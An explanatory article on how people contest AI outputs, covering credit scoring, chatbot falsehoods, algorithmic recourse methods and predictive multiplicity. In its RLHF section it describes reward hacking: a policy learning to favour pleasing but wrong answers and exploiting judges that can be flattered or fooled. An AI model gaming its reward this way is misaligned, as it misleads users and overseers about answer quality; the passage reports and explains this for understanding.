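# How AI outputs can be contested and appealed

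## What it takes to contest an AI output

People contest an AI output when they challenge it as wrong or unjustified and seek a remedy, meaning a reversal, a correction, compensation or some mix of these. The output may be a decision, such as a loan refusal, or text, such as a chatbot's answer. Some challenges are informal, like a complaint in the chat window. Others are appeals, which are formal requests for someone with the power to reverse a decision to review it. Feedback, such as clicking a thumbs-down button, is weaker than either because it gives the company a signal about an answer without seeking a remedy, and the company is free to do nothing with it.

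Huang and Grote (2026) recount in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that scholars began studying the subject seriously when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gave people a right to contest certain automated decisions. Most of that work concerns decisions about credit, jobs and benefits. Chatbots have added disputes over the statements a system produces.

### Three cases

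Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and the customer paid too much. When the customer complained, the airline answered that the chatbot "is a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions". The dispute ended with compensation for the customer. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines this case and 42 other real disputes over AI.

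In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) describes a loan applicant whom a lender's scoring model turns down. The lender gives her two reasons, a short credit history and too much debt for her income. Suppose her score was 0.73 and the lender required 0.80, figures taken from another of Stewart's examples. Stewart uses the applicant's case to show that reasons can help someone understand a decision without giving her any way to check it.

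Suppose a chatbot falsely tells anyone who asks about a particular schoolteacher that she was convicted of fraud. She has never used the chatbot.

| | Airline customer | Loan applicant | Schoolteacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | The user | The decision subject: the person about whom the system decides | A third party: neither user nor decision subject |
| Can they reach the system? | Yes, in the same chat | Only through the lender | Hardly: the statement appears in other people's chats |
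| What would put it right | The money back | A new decision, on correct data or under a fairer rule | An end to the statement, perhaps compensation |

Only the airline customer talks to the system. The applicant deals with a lender, which may have bought the score from another company. The teacher has no dealings with anyone involved, and the false sentence may be worded differently each time.

### The stages of a dispute

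*Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) breaks a dispute into six steps. A person discovers a harmful output, may ask for an explanation, weighs whether a challenge is worthwhile, argues for a change, and hears the system's side argue back. Somebody then decides whether the output stands. Diakopoulos calls this an idealized version. It is idealized mostly in assuming that the other side has to answer. A dispute can fail at any of these steps. Stewart lists the ways: people get no reasons, reasons without evidence, evidence but no forum to take it to, a forum without standards, or a win that changes nothing.

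People don't always find out about an AI output or the data behind it. The loan applicant knows about the refusal but may not know about the database entry that led to it. In *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring*, the German consumer federation vzbv calls for credit bureaus to be required to tell people when a company reports a missed payment, since such reports usually lower the score. The teacher may never learn of the fraud story, or may learn of it only when a parent mentions it.

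A person contesting an output also needs the reasons for it. Diakopoulos distinguishes an explanation, which describes how the output came about, from a justification, which argues that it is acceptable. If a bank refuses someone a loan, the explanation might be that the applicant's debt-to-income ratio is above a limit. The justification might be that lending above that limit breaks the bank's rules on responsible lending and could leave her with debt she can't afford. She can challenge the explanation by arguing that the bank has her income wrong, or the justification by arguing that a norm of fair lending should outweigh the limit.

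A person contesting an AI output needs evidence to challenge the explanation for it. In Stewart's survey of 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, people who obtained at least some of the evidence came out ahead in 101 of 109 concluded cases, while those who obtained none came out ahead in 1 of 11. The gap shouldn't be attributed to access to evidence alone, and Stewart doesn't do so. Eleven cases are very few, and strong claims probably attract better lawyers as well as more evidence.

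The decision subject then has to bring her challenge to someone. Huang and Grote point out that developers must show that a model is reliable overall, while she has to detect the error in her own case. She is contesting a decision already made, so algorithmic recourse, which is advice on what she could change to get a yes next time, is little help if the model got her case wrong.

The success of a challenge to an AI output depends on who judges it and whether they can make the operator answer. Diakopoulos emphasizes power, which courts, regulators and the press have in different ways and which an applicant on her own mostly lacks. In the cases that Pi and colleagues studied, operators denied responsibility, played down the harm, argued that the law didn't apply to them or kept the workings of the system secret. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes judging an appeal channel by whether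 the affected person can see how to challenge the decision, get a prompt and impartial review, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense.

Even a successful challenge may change nothing. Stewart gives the example of a credit bureau that admits an error but doesn't correct the record. In Idaho, a dispute over a formula that set budgets for Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, has run for fourteen years. The state claimed that the formula was a trade secret. The plaintiffs then argued that the state had denied them any meaningful chance to contest the cuts, and in 2017 they won a settlement that required a new formula. By 2026 the state had still not fully carried out the settlement. By contrast, the US eating-disorder organization NEDA shut down its chatbot the same year the dispute over it arose, although one of its executives had at first accused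 a user who complained of making things up. Pi and colleagues attribute such quick endings to harm that was immediate and easy to trace, and to cheap alternatives. Their cases come from press reports, earlier studies and an incident database, so complaints that failed without attracting attention are missing.

### Changing one output and changing the model

An output-level change alters a single output, as when a lender approves one loan or an airline refunds one fare. A model-level change alters the model, or the rules and filters around it, so that future outputs differ. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) allows for both in its formal definition. A challenge succeeds if it corrects the decision at once or leads to an adaptation of the system, such as a model update, a data revision or an audit.

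People can get individual redress without a change to the system, and the reverse also happens. Arkansas granted back pay in a dispute over an algorithm that had cut people's home-care hours, but it resisted an audit and withdrew the algorithm only later. Character.AI, a company that runs chatbots that play characters, restricted minors' access to chats under pressure from the press and regulators before any of the individual lawsuits against it had ended. British students who protested against the algorithm that set their A-level grades in 2020 got both corrected grades and the end of the algorithm.

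An output-level change is enough for the airline customer, though the next passenger may get the same wrong answer. The applicant needs her own refusal reversed, which requires no change to the model if a wrong figure caused it. But if the rule is unfair, everyone else refused under it has the same complaint. The teacher is in the worst position. The chatbot writes a new answer for each person who asks, so she has no single output to reverse, and little short of a model-level change would help her. Pi and colleagues found that such changes come more easily when a coalition applies pressure and the operator has a ready alternative, but the teacher is acting alone.

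### How a scoring model reaches a decision

A scoring model turns facts about a person, known as features, into a number. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, publishes how its current score works. Twelve features each earn points, which add up to a score from 100 to 999. For the feature it calls payment disruptions, SCHUFA gives 264 points to people who have none on record. Someone who has just settled a missed debt gets 100 points, then 135 after one year and 152 after two, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*.

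Suppose a woman has 460 points from the other eleven features, and a lender requires 600. (Both figures are invented.) She scores 724 and gets the loan if her record is clean, but a freshly settled debt lowers her score to 560, and the lender refuses her. If her other points stay the same, her score rises to 595 after a year, which is still too low, and to 612 after two years, which is enough. So if somebody else's freshly settled debt is added to her clean file by mistake, she loses 164 points and the loan. The refusal depends as much on the lender's threshold as on her score. Real banks also look at other data, so a person who wants to dispute a refusal may have to deal with two organizations.

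Plenty of scoring models add a step. The credit bureau CRIF uses logistic regression to calculate the probability that people will pay. In this method the model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds everything up to a total z, and squeezes z into a probability p between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A computer searches for the weights that best fit past records of who repaid and who didn't. A simplified model for the refused applicant could be z = 2 + 0.1 × (years of credit history) − 3 × (debt-to-income ratio). With five years of history and a ratio of 0.5, z is 1 and the probability p is 0.73. A decision rule then gives a yes if p is at or above a threshold and a no otherwise, as in *Logistic Regression II*, a set of university course notes from Data 100. At a threshold of 0.80, she doesn't get the loan. But suppose the lender has her income wrong and her true ratio is 0.35.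 Then z is 1.45, p is 0.81, and she gets the loan.

Correcting her income is an output-level change. The weights and the threshold apply to every applicant, so if she argues that the 0.80 threshold is too strict, she is asking for a model-level change.

Changes to a model can also create disputes. On 17 March 2026, SCHUFA replaced a scoring method that drew on about 250 data points with the present one. According to company figures reported by Huertas, 83 percent of consumers stayed in the same score class, 9 percent rose and 8 percent fell. A week later, a consumer complained to an advice centre in Bavaria that their score now rated only "good" although their finances had not worsened. The consumer wrote that the drop was neither transparent nor justified. vzbv (2026) collected several similar complaints. These people's files may contain no errors. They want a justification for their scores,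 but the published points give them only an explanation, in Diakopoulos's sense.

### How a language model learns to answer

A language model has no short list of features that could be published on a web page. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and companies train it in stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard training process.

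In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Most of the information in the model, including errors, comes from this stage. The resulting base model continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" Supervised fine-tuning addresses this by training the model to imitate good responses to many instructions.

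Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, comes next. People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From these choices trainers fit a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score r. The usual method borrows the curve from the credit example and applies it to the difference between two scores:

$$P(\text{people prefer A to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

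If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 73 percent. The language model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy, then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The full objective has a second term:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

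The goal is to find the policy π whose answers y to prompts x earn the highest average score, after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π_ref. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average, over answers generated by the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the new model and its probability under the old one. If the two models behave identically, the result is zero. The number β sets how heavily the divergence is penalized.

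Suppose the starting model gives a pleasing but wrong answer half the time and a correct but unwelcome one the other half, and the reward model mistakenly scores them 2 and 1. The starting model averages 1.5 and has no penalty. A policy that gives the pleasing answer 90 percent of the time averages 1.9, with a KL divergence of about 0.37. Subtracting β times that divergence leaves about 1.72 if β is 0.5, which is higher than the starting model's score, but about 1.16 if β is 2, which is lower.

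*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the penalty is there because reward models make this kind of mistake, and a policy trained only to raise the score may exploit them. Lambert describes the typical pattern, in which the score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers peaks and then declines. *What Broke & Why* (2026) says learned judges "can be flattered, padded, and fooled". RLHF is now one of several stages, and for mathematics and code, trainers often use a program to check the answer instead, but no such program can check whether a schoolteacher committed fraud.

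The training objective has no term for complaints, so an objection to an answer affects training only if somebody turns it into data, such as a fine-tuning example or a comparison for the reward model. A single comparison would have little effect. OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for RLHF, on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts.

### Where a challenge can enter

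People can object to an AI system before it produces any output. Alfrink (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, wants stakeholders to take part, in a way that makes room for conflict, while developers choose the data and design the decision process. Borrowers' groups could dispute the 0.80 threshold at this stage, when it is probably easy to change.

During the exchange, a user can argue with the chatbot, or a member of staff can correct or override a decision. This is fast and suits the airline customer, but it doesn't help people outside the conversation, and any concession from the chatbot normally applies only to that conversation. Some systems also act too quickly for anyone to step in. Moreira and colleagues give the example of trading bots.

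For appeals made after an output, Alfrink asks organizations to provide a way to receive, evaluate and answer disputes, and would let third parties bring them on behalf of individuals and groups. That would help the teacher, who has no account with the company and no decision to appeal.

Finally, companies can use challenges to train the next version of a model. The training data can include corrections and appeals, as well as much weaker signals. Lambert mentions ratings, but also users asking for a second answer, closing the tab or writing an angry message. The company may learn from all of this without having to reply to anyone, so the airline customer could help improve the next chatbot and still be out of pocket. The teacher sends no signal, and strangers who read the claim that she is a fraudster have no reason to press thumbs-down.

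## Contesting a decision and seeking algorithmic recourse

Suppose a lender scores applicants with the formula 0.02 × income − 0.03 × debt, with both amounts in thousands, and lends to anyone who scores at least 0.5. An applicant with an income of 40 and debts of 15 scores 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35, so the lender refuses her.

The applicant can accept the refusal as right and use algorithmic recourse to find out what to change before she applies again. Here, one option is to pay off 5,000 of debt, which would raise her score to 0.5. Or she can contest the refusal by claiming it was wrong when the lender made it. Suppose she had already paid off a loan of 5,000, but the lender's file didn't show the payment. Then her debts were 5,000 lower than the file showed, her score should have been 0.5, and the lender should have approved her application.

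If she follows the advice instead of contesting the decision, she pays off another 5,000, her recorded debts fall to 10,000, and she gets the loan. But she has spent 5,000 to make up for somebody else's mistake, and the error is still in her file.

### Two views of the same refusal

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes recourse from contestation by what the applicant believes. A loan applicant who seeks recourse agrees that she would probably not have repaid the loan, and wants to become someone who gets it and repays it. An applicant who contests the decision believes that she would have repaid all along, and wants the decision to reflect that.

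They also define two ways for a decision to be wrong. A refusal is normatively incorrect if the applicant would in fact have repaid. It is epistemically incorrect if her true features, judged by the true odds of repayment, clear the level of risk that the lender has chosen to accept. In symbols, with features x, outcome Y (1 for repayment) and risk threshold τ, the epistemically correct decision is

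$$d(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P(Y=1 \mid x) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The two can come apart. Suppose the lender wants better than a 60 percent chance of repayment, and 70 percent of people with her true features repay. Refusing her is epistemically incorrect, even if she would have lost her job and defaulted. If only half of such people repay, refusing her is epistemically correct, even if she is one of those who would have paid back every cent. Nobody can observe what a refused applicant would have done, so she will usually find it easier to argue about her features and the odds. (What evidence should be enough is a further question.)

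Huang and Grote add that recourse concerns future decisions, while contestation concerns one already made. Recourse also assumes cooperation, with the applicant trusting the decision and trusting that the advice reflects how the model works. Contestation is adversarial, and the lender may have reasons to hide an error that could lose it money or trust.

Contesting a decision and seeking recourse also call for different information. Recourse advice has to concern things a person can change, such as debt, while complaints about discrimination usually concern things a person can't easily change, such as race or age. "You would have got an interview if you were white" is useless as advice but a strong ground for a challenge. A company that gives rejected applicants only recourse advice therefore tells them little that they could use to challenge the decision.

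Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, cited by Huang and Grote, argue for recourse because people can pursue long-term goals only if they can find out how to avoid a bad decision next time. But recourse leaves the applicant to do the work of getting a better decision, which is unfair if the original decision was wrong. It doesn't help a schoolteacher whom a chatbot falsely calls a fraudster, since nothing about her needs to change.

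### How wide is contestation?

Researchers disagree about how much the word "contestable" should cover. Huang and Grote take a narrow view, on which a decision is contestable if the person it concerns gets information good enough to support a demand to revoke it. They use "revoke" to cover a review, a correction or a rerun as well as a reversal. They require only evidence good enough to trigger a review, not evidence good enough to overturn the decision.

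Freiesleben and colleagues also focus on reversing one decision, but they limit the grounds for contesting it by taking the lender's principles and accepted level of risk as given. In their account, an applicant can argue that her debts were 10 and not 15, but not that a threshold of 0.5 is too strict. They reason that most disputes never reach a court, so the applicant has to persuade the lender, and she has a better chance if she holds it to its own standards. Huang and Grote allow broader grounds, since they include discrimination even if the lender's model works as intended.

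*Contestable AI by Design* takes the broad view that a contestable system is open and responsive to human intervention throughout its life, including during development. Its framework, drawn from a review of the literature, has five system features and six development practices. One feature is a second automated system, outside the organization, that checks decisions and flags disagreements for human review. Another is a way to request review by people with the authority to change the decision. The practices include involving affected groups early, monitoring the system after launch, and having outsiders oversee it.

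The narrow view has a clear test of success, which is whether the applicant gets her decision changed. Developers also know to hand over information about her own decision, which Huang and Grote distinguish from evidence that the model works well overall. But the applicant can bring a narrow challenge only after she has been harmed, and everyone else refused under the same unfair rule has to find out and complain separately.

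The broad view deals with this better. *Contestable AI by Design* criticizes appeal procedures for handling decisions one at a time, and suggests publicizing appeals so that people can compare how they were treated and find others in the same position. But the broad view covers so much that human review is only one of its eleven items. A lender could do well on the other ten, which include workshops, documentation and monitoring, and still leave a refused applicant with nobody to appeal to.

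A definition between the two seems more useful. Contestation requires an output to challenge, but the grounds can include the rule behind it. The applicant can then argue both that her file is wrong and that the 0.5 threshold is unfair. A borrowers' group that comments on a draft formula is making a valuable contribution to its design, but this isn't contestation because there is no decision to reverse yet.

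### The cheapest change that gets a yes

Recourse has a standard mathematical form. Let x be the applicant's features, f the scoring model and t the threshold. The task is to find the change a that costs her least, among the set A(x) of changes that are feasible for her, and that lifts her score to the threshold:

$$\min_{a \in A(x)} c(x,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+a) \ge t$$

*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a review of the field, credits Ustun and colleagues with one of the first methods for algorithmic recourse. Their method used integer programming, which optimizes over whole-number choices, to find the easiest change that would alter a linear model's decision.

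The applicant above is short by 0.15. Each thousand of extra income adds 0.02 and each thousand of debt paid off adds 0.03. So she needs 5 less debt, or 7.5 more income, or some mixture. Which of these is cheapest depends on how the lender measures cost:

| Assumption about cost | Cheapest advice |
|---|---|
| A thousand of either is equally hard | Pay off 5 |
| A thousand of income is half as hard as a thousand of debt | Earn 7.5 more |
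| Cost is the straight-line distance between old and new features | Earn about 2.3 more and pay off about 3.5 |
| A thousand of either is equally hard, but she can pay off at most 3 | Pay off 3 and earn 3 more |

The scoring model is the same in every row. The advice changes only because the assumptions about the applicant's life change, and the lender knows much less about that life than about its own model.

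Developers usually write the cost function by hand. Madaan and Bedathur (2026), in *Follow the Herd*, propose learning it from records of how people's circumstances change over time. They assume that common changes are cheap ones, and set the cost of moving from one state to another in proportion to the negative logarithm of its probability:

$$c(x' \mid x) \propto -\log p(x' \mid x)$$

If 20 percent of people in the applicant's position pay off 5,000 within a year and 5 percent raise their income by 7,500, the costs are 1.6 and 3.0 (using natural logarithms), so the method recommends paying off the debt. This avoids much guesswork, but an uncommon change isn't necessarily difficult for her. If employers have rarely promoted people like her, the method assigns a promotion a high cost and steers her away from it. Madaan and Bedathur report lower costs than existing methods, but they tested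 their method on two synthetic datasets and a third in which they simulated the changes over time.

Lenders might prefer to give everyone in a group the same advice, which is easier to publish and check. *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (2026) describes the tradeoff this creates. Suppose one applicant needs to pay off 5 units of debt and another needs to pay off 8. Advising both to pay off 5 would not be enough for the second applicant, while advising both to pay off 8 would make the first pay 3 more than necessary. For a fixed set of groups, making the advice work for more people can never make it less demanding.

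### Advice as a sequence of steps

People usually change their finances in steps, and some steps make others possible. *Amortized Generation of Sequential Algorithmic Recourses for Black-box Models* (Verma, Hines and Dickerson, 2021) therefore treats recourse as a reinforcement-learning problem. Its method, FastAR, represents the applicant's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken.

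A state is a list of the applicant's features, such as an income of 40 and debts of 15. An action is a feasible change to one feature, such as paying off another thousand. A transition rule gives the state that follows, and can include chance and side effects. In one of their examples, a step up in education has a 50 percent chance of also moving the person into the next age group. The rule also blocks impossible moves, such as getting younger. Finally, each action earns a reward. In simplified form this is

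$$r(s,a) = -c(s,a) + 100 \times \mathbf{1}[\text{the new state gets a yes}]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the model approves the new state and 0 otherwise. FastAR also gives a small reward for getting closer to approval, and can charge extra for states that look unlike any real person in the data.

Suppose each step of a thousand subtracts 1 point. Paying off debt takes five steps and earns 100 − 5 = 95 points. Raising income takes eight steps, because seven leave her at 0.49, and earns 92 points, so training favours the debt route. FastAR also multiplies each later reward by another factor of 0.99, so long routes lose a little more.

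In this recourse setting, the policy is an adviser that picks the applicant's next step, whereas in RLHF it is the language model whose answers people may want to dispute. The lender's model stays fixed. The adviser learns how to get applicants approved under the lender's rule, but its training never tests whether that rule is fair.

Verma and colleagues trained a small neural network on each of three public datasets to make the decisions, then used FastAR to generate advice for everyone with an unfavourable prediction. They compared FastAR with nine other approaches, including a greedy one that always takes the step with the highest immediate reward.

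| Dataset | People needing advice | FastAR reaches a yes | Greedy method reaches a yes | FastAR's seconds per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 257 | 97.3% | 49.8% | 0.07 |
| Adult Income | 7,229 | 100% | 97.7% | 0.015 |
| Credit Default | 5,363 | 99.9% | 65.1% | 0.051 |

Planning ahead clearly helped on the two credit datasets. Another baseline, DiCE-Random, always found a way to a favorable decision on all three datasets, but it asked for bigger changes. FastAR was also the fastest method, because it learns one policy and reuses it, whereas most methods solve a new problem for each person. Its advice never broke its constraints, but only because the transition rule makes that impossible.

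These numbers show that the advice changes the classifier's output in theory, but no real applicant followed it. The advice also changed only 1.0 to 1.2 features per person on average, so most of these sequences probably moved one feature repeatedly in the same direction. The results don't reveal much about the harder plans that motivated the method, such as taking a degree, working part-time and then finding a better job.

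An applicant may also fail to follow the advice exactly. If she pays off 4,500 instead of 5,000, her score is 0.485 and the lender refuses her again. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) uses a Markov decision process to look for advice that still works when people carry it out imperfectly. Advice can allow for shortfalls by aiming above the threshold, but then every applicant has to do more.

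### Why people who follow the advice may still be refused

The simple form of the problem assumes that changing one feature doesn't affect the others. Suppose the applicant takes a job that pays 7,500 more, but has to borrow 5,000 for a car to get there. Her score is 0.02 × 47.5 − 0.03 × 20 = 0.35, the same as before. Side effects can also help. If she earns 5,000 more and uses 2,000 of it to pay off debt, she scores 0.51, although neither change alone would have been enough. Advice that accounts for these effects needs a causal model, which describes which features affect which others, and lenders rarely have a complete one.

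The lender may also update its model before she reapplies. If it raises the weight on debt from 0.03 to 0.035 while she is paying off her 5,000, her new score will be 0.45. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which shifts over time or between places made advice invalid, and even retraining on the same data could invalidate it.

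König and colleagues study a less obvious cause, the advice itself. If many people follow it, they change the data the company later uses to retrain its model. The researchers call advice performatively valid if the retrained model still accepts everyone the old model would have accepted, no matter how much of the new data comes from people who followed the advice.

The paper's running example is a company that screens applicants for software jobs. In its past data, good candidates tend to have a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A degree makes people better at the job, but GitHub activity is mostly a sign that they are already good, and free tools can fake it. If the company advises rejected applicants to be more active on GitHub, many will fake it, the retrained model will learn to ignore the activity, and the advice will stop working.

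So König and colleagues recommend advising only changes that make people better qualified. Improvement-focused recourse, a method that König and others had developed earlier, looks for the cheapest action that does this with at least a chosen probability:

$$\min_a c(x,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(L=1 \mid x, \text{do}(a)) \ge t_r$$

Here L = 1 means that the person is actually qualified after acting, do(a) means carrying out the action along with its side effects, and t_r is the required probability of success. Ordinary causal recourse has the same form but requires only a favorable prediction from the model, which a person can get by faking activity.

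In experiments on five kinds of synthetic data and one real college-admissions dataset, König and colleagues retrained the model after applicants had followed the advice. In the admissions case, acceptance rates for people who had followed ordinary counterfactual or causal advice fell by nearly 80 percent. Rates for those who had followed improvement-focused advice didn't fall in any setting. The researchers had made superficial changes easier than real ones to bring out the difference between the methods, so the 80 percent drop shows how badly ordinary advice can fail but is little evidence of how often it does.

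Even advice to make a real improvement can lead a retrained model to reject the people who follow it. In another example from the paper, half of all applicants have a degree, and the company interviews anyone with at least a 50 percent chance of being qualified. Of those with degrees, 55 percent are qualified, so the company interviews them all. Applicants without degrees are active on GitHub only if they are qualified, so the company rejects exactly the unqualified ones and advises them to get a degree. They do, and about 18 percent of them become qualified. But if these returning applicants make up a fifth of the new data, the qualified share of all degree holders drops to about 43 percent. The retrained model then rejects everyone with a degree, including people the company would have interviewed before.

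Requiring at least an even chance of becoming qualified would have blocked this advice but left those applicants with none. The company could stop using GitHub activity in its decisions, but its predictions might get much worse.

Where places are limited, advice to rejected applicants can fail even if the model is not retrained. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four candidates and two places. The lowest successful score is 0.51, so the two rejected candidates raise their scores to 0.51 and reapply. A stronger newcomer takes one of the places, so only one of the two gets in. In the paper's simulations, advice to aim for the previous threshold worked for only about 40 percent of those who carried it out and reapplied.

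Ceccon and colleagues trained a policy to set a more ambitious target based on who is likely to reapply. This made the advice much more reliable, but fewer people managed to follow it, especially when it had to stay valid for five rounds of applications instead of one. In *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, Jabbari (2026) chooses which rejected people should get advice and what score each should aim for. Individual targets made the advice more reliable but required more effort from applicants. A common target was generally the better trade-off unless reliability had to be high.

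None of this creates more places. The more ambitious targets lift returning candidates above new ones, who then lose out instead. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) extends the problem to many applicants and many providers, so someone might do better by applying elsewhere.

An applicant who pays off 5,000 on a lender's advice and is refused again has a fair complaint, but it doesn't fit well under the narrow view of contestation because the second refusal may be correct under the updated model. The problem was the advice, and she has already spent money following it. A lender could take on this risk by promising to honour its advice for, say, a year. A university with a fixed number of places couldn't safely promise that to everyone it turns down.

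## Evidence that should overturn a decision

An applicant who contests a refusal needs evidence that gives the lender a reason to reverse it. Freiesleben and colleagues have worked out formally which evidence does this. They argue that the usual methods for explaining a model's decisions aren't enough, and that an applicant has a stronger case if she can show that equally good models disagree, that her data contain errors, or that the model never considered relevant facts.

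### Four ways for a decision to be wrong

Their account compares the lender's actual decision with the normatively correct one, d*, which depends on whether she would repay, and the epistemically correct one, d(x), which depends on whether the true odds p(x), given her true features x, exceed the risk threshold τ. The lender knows neither the outcome nor the true odds. It has the features in its file, x̃, and a model's estimate of the odds, p̂, and these produce the actual decision:

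$$\hat d(\tilde x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat p(\tilde x) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Comparing these gives four levels of contestability, listed from the strongest ground for reversal to the weakest. "Near" means within a chosen distance of the applicant's recorded features.

| Level | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | d̂(x̃) ≠ d* | The lender refused someone who would have repaid |
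| Epistemic contestability | d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x) | The lender refused someone whose true features and odds clear its threshold |
| Somewhere contestability | d̂(x′) ≠ d(x′) for some x′ near x̃ | The model gets the decision wrong for her or for someone similar |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | p̂(x′) ≠ p(x′) for some x′ near x̃ | The model's estimate is off for her or for someone similar, perhaps without affecting any decision |

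If her file is accurate, an epistemically incorrect decision implies both weaker levels, since she counts as a point near herself. The implication fails if the file is wrong, because even a flawless model will refuse her if it is given somebody else's debts.

Evidence at the two "somewhere" levels is a poor reason to reverse a decision. Nearly every model makes mistakes somewhere, and the lender can reply that the model made none in her case.

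### Why explanations of the model fall short

An applicant might check an explanation of the model against common sense. If the explanation implies that asking for a bigger loan would have improved her chances, something seems wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues show that even if her intuition is correct, which is the best case for her, the error may lie elsewhere.

A counterfactual explanation gives a slightly different set of features that would have changed the decision. In one example, a model trained on German credit data refuses an applicant who asks for 1,344 but would approve the same person for 1,382. The model was deliberately overfitted and is right 68 percent of the time, while approving everyone would be right about 70 percent of the time. Two such similar applications should surely get the same answer, so one of the decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval.

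Their first counterexample shows how this can happen. Suppose the lender uses a single feature x between 0 and 1 that equals the true chance of repayment, so p(x) = x, and approves anyone above 0.5. Its model is badly wrong:

$$\hat p(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & \text{if } x < 0.5 \\ 2 - 2x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An applicant with an input value of 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40, and the lender refuses her. She learns that an input of 0.26 would have given her an estimate of 0.52, enough for a loan. She argues that people at 0.20 and 0.26 are too alike to be treated differently. She is right, but the model's mistake is at 0.26, so the lender was correct to refuse her and should also refuse applicants at 0.26.

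LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) runs the model on many slightly altered versions of a person's data and fits a linear formula to the results. The formula's weights show whether raising each feature raises or lowers the estimate nearby. If a weight has the wrong sign and the formula fits closely enough, some of the nearby estimates must be wrong, but the decisions may all be right. In the example above, the model's estimate falls as x rises around 0.6, although the true odds go up. Everyone with x between 0.5 and 0.7 still correctly gets a loan.

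Anchors, the third method, searches for a short rule such that the model almost always gives similar people who meet it the same decision. Suppose it finds that the model refuses nearly all similar people who want a loan for more than 31 months, but the applicant believes good savings are reason enough to approve such a loan. If she is right and enough of these people have good savings, the model is wrong about some of them.

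This last result needs qualifying when a correct rule covers the applicant herself. Her refusal then contradicts the rule, so the refusal itself is epistemically incorrect, which is a stronger finding than an error somewhere. The person in the paper's counterexample falls outside the rule. An applicant covered by it wouldn't need Anchors, but she would have to convince the lender that her rule is correct, and plausible rules often have exceptions. For example, a high salary seems a sufficient reason to grant a loan, but the applicant may also have debts.

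### When a counterfactual is enough

Huang and Grote also find that a counterfactual explanation is usually a poor basis for a challenge, except in cases of discrimination. A candidate who would have got an interview if he were white is complaining that race made any difference at all, so it doesn't matter whether the error lies in his case or a neighbouring one.

Other cases need more evidence. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. It would help him to know that a better score would have got him an interview, but he would also have to show that his score reflected his disorder and that the disorder was irrelevant to the work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support this, which another candidate with the same score might not have.

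Every decision also has many true counterfactuals, and a company can pick a harmless one, such as that the candidate would have got the job with a PhD. A proper check for discrimination has to test many counterfactuals, because a model might reject someone who would have passed only as a white man. Changing only that person's race or only their sex would still produce a rejection. With two such features there are three combinations of changes to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

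Huang and Grote therefore want people to be able to test their own hypotheses by querying the model several times. The number of queries would have to be limited, since repeated queries can expose personal data or allow someone to reconstruct the model. They suggest having case workers help people choose what to ask.

### Disagreement among equally good models

Developers make many choices in training a model that the data doesn't determine, such as the random numbers that training starts from. Different choices can produce models that are equally good overall but make different predictions about the same person. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

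Suppose the lender trains 100 such models, and 38 approve the applicant while 62 refuse her. If approving her is correct, 62 models are wrong about her, and if refusing her is correct, 38 are. Either way, at least 38 are wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues turn this into a general lower bound, assuming that her data are accurate:

$$P\big(\hat d(x) \neq d(x)\big) \ge \min\big\{P(\hat d(x)=1),\; P(\hat d(x)=0)\big\}$$

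The 38 percent is a lower bound on the chance that a model drawn from the training process decides her case wrongly. It is not a lower bound on the chance that her refusal is wrong, because the correct decision for her is fixed. If she should be refused, the 38 models that approved her are wrong and the lender's model is right. The bound is 38 percent whether or not she should be refused, so it can't show whether the refusal was correct. It also misses errors that the models share. If all 100 models refuse her, the bound is zero, even if they are all wrong.

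So multiplicity on its own seems to me a weaker ground for reversal than the paper suggests.

It shows that the lender may have had no good reason to choose a model that refuses her over one that approves her, so the lender should look at her case again.

One way to settle such cases is to give the person the benefit of the doubt. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) tested this with data from RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess inmates' risk of reoffending. They built 78 models of similar accuracy and applied them to 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 agreed on nearly 70 percent of them, and most disagreements were about people close to the threshold.

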